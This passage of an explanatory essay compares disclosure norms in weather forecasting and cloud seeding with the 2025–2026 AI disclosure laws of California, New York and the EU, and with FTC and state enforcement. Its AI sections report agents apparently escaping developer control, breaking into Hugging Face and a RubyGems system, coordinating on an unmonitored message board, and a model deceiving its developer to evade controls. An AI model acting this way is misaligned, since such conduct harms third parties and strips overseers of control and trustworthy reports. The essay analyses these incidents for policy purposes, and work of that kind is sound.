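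Physical evaluation can be much quicker. Researchers check whether the cloud contains liquid water below freezing, whether the silver iodide reaches it, and whether new ice crystals then form, grow and fall. Geerts and Rauber conclude that recent such work has given seeding cold-season mountain clouds a robust scientific basis. How much extra snow seeding produces over a whole season is still uncertain.

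Physical evidence can be misleading too. Photographs from the 1940s convinced many people that cloud seeding worked because they showed cleared paths through clouds where a seeding aircraft had flown. Geerts and Rauber point out that the propellers, rather than the seeding, could have formed the ice crystals, or that air pushed down behind the aircraft could have cleared the cloud. A physical explanation therefore also needs a comparison, such as a flight through a similar cloud without seeding.

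Researchers cannot examine the chain of events unless they know what the operator released, where and when. This norm depends on knowing the method more than any other that meteorologists adopted. The American Meteorological Society no longer formally backs it, because both statements have expired. *Statements of the AMS in Force* lists a 2022 statement on climate intervention but none specifically on cloud seeding.

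### The law on reporting weather modification

The Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1972 requires anyone who tries to change the weather in the United States to report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency that includes the National Weather Service. NOAA must keep the reports and share them with the public as fully as practicable.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked how well this worked by examining a representative sample of 111 of the 1,084 files in NOAA's public database (*Weather Modification*, 2026).

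| Requirement | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| Initial report at least 10 days before the activity | An estimated 78% had at least one error |
| Map of the target and control areas | Missing from an estimated 32% of initial reports and incomplete in another 36% |
| Interim and final reports with the amounts of substances used | An estimated 21% had at least one error; the form had no specific space for units |
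| Public record of activities | No report from before 1999; activities missing for four of the 10 states checked |
| Fine of up to $10,000 for knowingly failing to report | NOAA had never imposed one |

Some of these errors may be trivial, but the missing maps matter. A control area is a nearby place that the operator leaves unseeded for comparison. Naming it before seeding starts prevents the operator from choosing a conveniently dry one afterwards, which was one of the faults in the early experiments. The law rightly requires this information before seeding starts, but only about a third of initial reports contain a complete map.

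NOAA does not assess whether the reports are scientifically valid or look for missing ones. Two operators gave GAO evidence that they had submitted reports that were not in the database, so missing reports were not always the operators' fault. NOAA told GAO that it lacked resources and that its role was to oversee reporting, not weather modification itself. NOAA agreed with GAO's recommendations, which included written guidance for checking that reports are complete.

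Commercial secrecy is also a problem in cloud seeding. In a December 2024 assessment, GAO suggested that NOAA could ask operators what their seeding flares contain, but warned that some might withhold this information for proprietary reasons. Without it, researchers would find it harder to compare different companies' results.

In September 2025 a congressional subcommittee held a hearing on weather modification, published as the House Oversight Committee's *Playing God with the Weather* (2025). Roger Pielke Jr., a policy researcher, asked Congress to improve reporting under the 1972 law. He also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to assess how effective past projects had been, and whether anyone could ever measure their effectiveness with certainty. The federal advisory committee had tried to answer much the same question almost seventy years earlier. The subcommittee's chairwoman and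 its senior Democrat, Melanie Stansbury, disagreed sharply about climate change, but Stansbury agreed that weather modification needed more research and possibly more regulation.

### How well the norms have held

The best argument for these norms is that they let ordinary people reject extravagant claims easily. A couple planning a wedding can learn, without running a trial or seeing the company's method, that a forecast of sunshine three months ahead is worth very little, because the American Meteorological Society's advice tells the public so. Anyone who does want to run a trial can use standard scores and public weather records, as Jon Nese's students did with AccuWeather.

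The norms have also allowed real progress. Until about 1980, seasonal forecasters relied entirely on statistical patterns that they could not explain well. They later learned how the Pacific Ocean affects the atmosphere, built models of the process and showed that their forecasts had measurable skill. By 2001 the society accepted seasonal forecasts for some places and seasons, in the same statement that dismissed long-range daily forecasts. A forecaster with a secret method and a real discovery could have won acceptance in the same way, but only by revealing at least part of the method.

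The main argument against the norms is that companies can ignore them and stay in business. According to a writer at UGA Extension, Elliot Abrams, one of AccuWeather's lead forecasters, said in a conversation at a conference that the company acknowledged it had no useful skill beyond ten days, and that anything later was "purely for entertainment". This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, the company accepted the limit in private and sold the longer forecasts anyway because customers wanted them.

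Such claims have appeared even at the society's own meetings. *Accurate Long Range Weather Forecasts From 1 Day To 300 Days* (Lezak, 2017), a talk on behalf of a company called Weather2020, was on the programme for a conference in June 2017. A customer could easily mistake a place on the programme for approval, although including a talk is not the same as endorsing it, and other meteorologists at a conference can ask hard questions.

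Cloud seeding has continued without the evidence the society asked for. In 2024, state and local agencies in nine states were spending or planning to spend at least $20 million on it. Geerts and Rauber write that public confidence in seeding is generally high where it takes place, despite decades of scientific reports that its effects are uncertain.

This can be rational. Suppose a programme costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of producing extra water worth $10 million. The expected benefit is $2 million, so a water agency could sensibly pay for it while doubting that it works. The society accepted in 2010 that a large potential benefit could justify a small investment. But the agency still needs a realistic estimate of the chance of success, and it will struggle to get one if operators leave out their control areas and nobody asks for the missing maps.

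## Disclosure rules for AI developers

Until 2025, AI developers mostly decided for themselves what to publish about safety. California and the European Union now require some disclosure, and New York will from January 1, 2027. None of the three requires developers to publish their training methods in full, and under all three, developers give some of the most useful information to a regulator instead of the public.

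### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue in the previous year was above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, and in which a model did one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. If the developer significantly changes its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also follow the framework,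 so breaking its own safety policy is now illegal. Vague commitments, such as a statement that the company "may" consult experts, are still hard to break.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The law doesn't say how detailed the summaries must be. It also covers only assessments made under the developer's own framework, so a developer can leave out an unfavourable test that its framework does not require.

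A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries go only to the state, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

Developers may redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. This is better than omitting information silently, because readers know that something is missing. But the law doesn't require anyone to compare the redacted and full versions.

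The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a false statement was an honest mistake, because the evidence is in the developer's internal records.

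The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that lied about catastrophic risk would break the ban without facing this penalty.

Earlier drafts were stricter. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly describes a version with yearly third-party audits from 2030, which the final law does not require. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, late changes lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and had developers file internal risk assessments confidentially instead of disclosing them publicly. The change to confidential filing matters more since the Hugging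 Face break-in, because the model mainly responsible was internal.

SB 53 protects some employees who disclose what their company keeps secret. If staff who work on these risks tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, the law bars the developer from punishing them for it. This protection doesn't cover public disclosures, such as David Robinson's article about OpenAI in *The Atlantic*.

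### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would change it, and signed the changes in March 2026. The amended act "closely tracks" California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The main differences are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a more active regulator. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to write and enforce detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could use these powers to specify what a useful summary must contain, which California's law leaves open.

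The EU's AI Act relies more on confidential disclosure. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, and a separate California law requires them to post documentation about training data. But the EU's AI Office can demand much more in private, including a model's architecture, number of parameters and training method. It can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

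A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model, and usually have outsiders evaluate the model too. They need to publish summaries only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

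| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | Safety framework and risk documents | Summary of training content; safety summaries where necessary |
| Sent to a regulator | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Company disclosures; incident reports | Technical documentation on request; full framework and model reports; incident reports |
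| Redactions | For trade secrets, security and safety, with reasons | On similar grounds | For safeguards and commercial secrets |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

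A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California. The EU can fine a developer for giving the regulator incorrect or misleading information, while California's ban on false statements also covers what a developer tells the public.

### Incidents that the rules miss

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it did not cover the attack. The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

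The gap comes from the definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale described above. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. As a result, the law left out most of the near misses that could give the early warning of catastrophes it was meant to provide.

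The European code is broader on this point. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if nobody is hurt. But the AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market, so it may not cover a research model that a company never meant to release.

None of these deadlines makes a developer search for incidents, because each one starts only when the developer learns of an incident. A developer that rarely examines its logs will therefore meet every deadline while having little to report. Even a 24-hour deadline would not have produced a report on the RubyGems attack that summer, because OpenAI's staff reportedly learned of their agents' role only after outsiders had traced it.

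After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the law, also said California needed to ensure the government received enough information about serious incidents.

Even when developers report incidents, the public will learn little about them. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, starting in 2027. Anonymity may encourage more candid reports, but nobody outside the government will be able to match an incident to a company's safety claims.

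### Lawsuits over safety claims

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

Part of the complaint concerns OpenAI's public claims that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that these claims were misleading because the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own policies. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).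 That may be a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but it has no bearing on whether the company's statements were accurate.

The case has already produced information that OpenAI had not volunteered. According to the complaint, the company admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This may be a wider category than the "small number of cases" the company described in July, so the two are hard to compare. Bonta also says OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about, and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A subpoena is therefore stronger than a letter from a member of Congress, but a company can still resist it for months.

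Other cases are under way. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. If any of these cases reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, a judge could order companies to produce internal records. Companies usually ask the court to keep such records confidential, so the public may not see them unless there is a trial.

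### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence it needs depends on the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider adequate.

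The FTC can ask a company for the evidence it had when it made a claim, so it doesn't always have to prove that the claim is false. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing on general writing had found 53% accuracy, little better than chance. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

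The same rule could apply to a statement like OpenAI's that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor. This is a factual comparison, so the FTC could check whether OpenAI had test results to support it, without publishing those results. A statement that catastrophic risk is "low" is much harder to challenge, because it is partly a judgement about events that have never happened.

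Most of the people OpenAI's agents harmed were also not its customers, so nobody had misled them into buying anything. The FTC can handle such cases under its power over unfair practices, which covers substantial injuries that people cannot reasonably avoid and that are not outweighed by benefits.

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On October 14 it sent both companies document demands, each more than 50 pages long (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It asked for material on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, which would let it compare what each company advertised with what its staff knew. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives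 (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). These demands for evidence are not a finding that either company broke the law.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order that the company must obey for many years. In 2011 it required Google to have independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years. Breaking an order can be expensive; Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019. A similar order against an AI developer could require regular outside checks of its safety claims, even if Congress never passed an AI law.

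### Current proposals

A broad federal AI bill before Congress has support from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic but had not passed by mid-November, according to Barmann. The Trump administration has announced that AI companies must immediately notify the government of incidents, Curi reported in October. Companies have also begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that the president set out, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

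Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger rules for leading developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the companies. He would let the government block risky training and would have a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

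Evaluators working inside OpenAI could have seen the agents' message board while agents were still writing on it, and asked why nobody was running the monitoring software. If the law guaranteed evaluators' access, a company couldn't withdraw it, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's. But Amodei's proposal would help the public judge a safety claim only if the evaluators could publish their conclusions.

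On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that the United Kingdom would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Such an agreement could prevent companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. Its value for checking safety claims will depend on details that governments have yet to negotiate, such as which incidents must be reported and who may see the reports.

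### Four possible duties

These laws and proposals combine four different duties. Each helps with different safety claims and has a rough counterpart in weather forecasting.

| Duty | Claims it helps most to check | Counterpart in weather forecasting | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the method | Abilities and tendencies | Preisendorfer and Mobley's account of how they built their simple rule | Public summaries of training data |
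| Publish the full record | Safeguards | Finley's table of hits, misses and false alarms | California's summaries of test results |
| Show the method to a confidential checker | Tendencies, internal models and compliance with policy | Peer examination of certified consulting meteorologists | The EU AI Office's powers |
| Claim only what can be tested | Any claim that gives a number and conditions | The American Meteorological Society's advice on how far ahead to forecast | The FTC's demand for a reasonable basis |

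Publishing the method would let outsiders rerun a developer's tests of what a model can do. It would also help them judge claims about the model's tendencies, since good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if training taught the model to hide bad behaviour. METR had to ask Anthropic privately whether training had penalised its model's written reasoning, which any researcher could have checked if the method had been published. But a published method doesn't show whether staff followed it in the rush before a launch.

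A full record is most useful for safeguards, because attacks on them are frequent and have clear results. The record would cover the tests, every known failure in use, how much the system was used, and how thoroughly the company searched for problems. Suppose a company reports three incidents after searching 10% of its logs. If incidents are spread evenly across the logs, the true number is about 30, so a reader told only of "three incidents" would greatly underestimate the total.

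A full record is much less informative about a catastrophe that has never happened. It also can't show whether a company followed its policy unless it includes dated decisions and the reasons for them. A confidential checker is better placed to examine those, and can also study unreleased models. Deeper access justifies more confidence, as in the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. The equivalent check in meteorology is weaker, because the peers who certify a consultant examine the person and not each forecasting method.

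If developers had a duty to claim only what can be tested, they would have to word their claims differently. A developer might say that testers made 3,000 independent attempts to defeat a safeguard and all failed, instead of saying that the safeguard makes misuse "very unlikely". An outsider could then use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the safeguard's failure rate against attempts of that kind. The developer could keep its training method secret but would have to describe the attempts.

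A duty strict enough to bar untestable claims would stop developers from either warning or reassuring people about the worst risks, because nobody can test a claim about extinction by waiting to see. A more sensible rule would let developers state untestable judgements but require them to label these as judgements and give their reasons. Meteorologists similarly allow discussion of the coming season but advise against a detailed forecast for a particular day in it.

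### Arguments for and against wider disclosure

The first argument for wider disclosure is accountability. Before SB 53, a company that broke a voluntary safety promise faced little more than criticism. Now a large developer in California must follow its published framework and explain any significant change to it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A developer can still comply by following a weak framework, but critics need to read the framework to show that it is weak.

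Disclosure also helps people find mistakes. Suppose 20 experts read a safety report independently and each has a 10% chance of noticing a particular error. The chance that at least one of them notices it is about 88%, compared with 50% for a confidential reviewer who has a 50% chance of noticing it alone. But if the evidence of the error is only in material that the public version leaves out, the 20 experts have no chance of noticing it, while the reviewer still has a 50% chance. The missing answer in Anthropic's employee survey was an error of this kind.

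Security is a good reason to withhold some details. The California Legislature made incident reports confidential on the grounds that publishing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response. If a developer can fix a weakness, delaying publication is usually enough. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. Delay does not help with instructions for a biological weapon, which would be as dangerous next year as today. Only a few vetted checkers should see those, but a developer can still publish how many tests it ran and what it concluded.

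Trade secrets are a weaker reason for hiding results than for hiding methods. A competitor learns little from the number of times a filter failed. A detailed account of training might let the competitor build a similar model more cheaply, which would discourage investment and could speed up an AI race that many safety researchers want to slow. Disclosing methods only to a confidential checker avoids most of this problem, provided the checker does not later join a competitor and share the secrets.

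Wider disclosure can also ruin the tests, because future models may train on published questions. Developers could reduce this problem by first publishing only a digital fingerprint of the questions, then publishing the questions themselves after retiring them. Retired questions may still resemble the new ones, so developers would need to replace their tests more thoroughly than they otherwise might.

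A penalty for misleading statements could make companies say less. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, argues that silence about catastrophic risk would be safer for a company than a statement a court might later call false. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, but less of a problem for risk reports, because a large developer must publish those anyway and the good-faith exception protects employees' honest warnings as well as the company's reassurances. Legislators could reduce the problem further by protecting warnings explicitly.

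Reporting takes a larger share of a small company's revenue because much of the work is the same for a company of any size. If a set of reports costs $1 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 5% at one that earns $20 million. To limit this burden, SB 53 requires smaller developers to disclose only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. But because the law measures size by revenue, a young company with no sales yet could raise billions from investors and train one of the most powerful models in the world without owing the public a summary of the model's risks.

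Outsiders may also be unable to tell who is covered, because developers don't always reveal how much computing power they used for training. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, and to consider whether outsiders could check if a developer meets them.

Some critics see the whole effort as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase for Amodei's plan in November. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can pay for evaluators and lawyers, which their smaller rivals may be unable to afford. People also move between the companies and the groups that advise on the rules. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group has since joined Anthropic,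 and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

The charge that regulation protects the leading developers is stronger against some rules than others. A power to block training could protect them if officials used it mainly against newcomers. A duty to publish test results burdens the leaders most, since they have the most models and incidents to report, and it gives their rivals and critics information to use against them. Industry influence has also helped weaken regulation in California, where the final law has lower penalties and makes less information public than legislators had first proposed.
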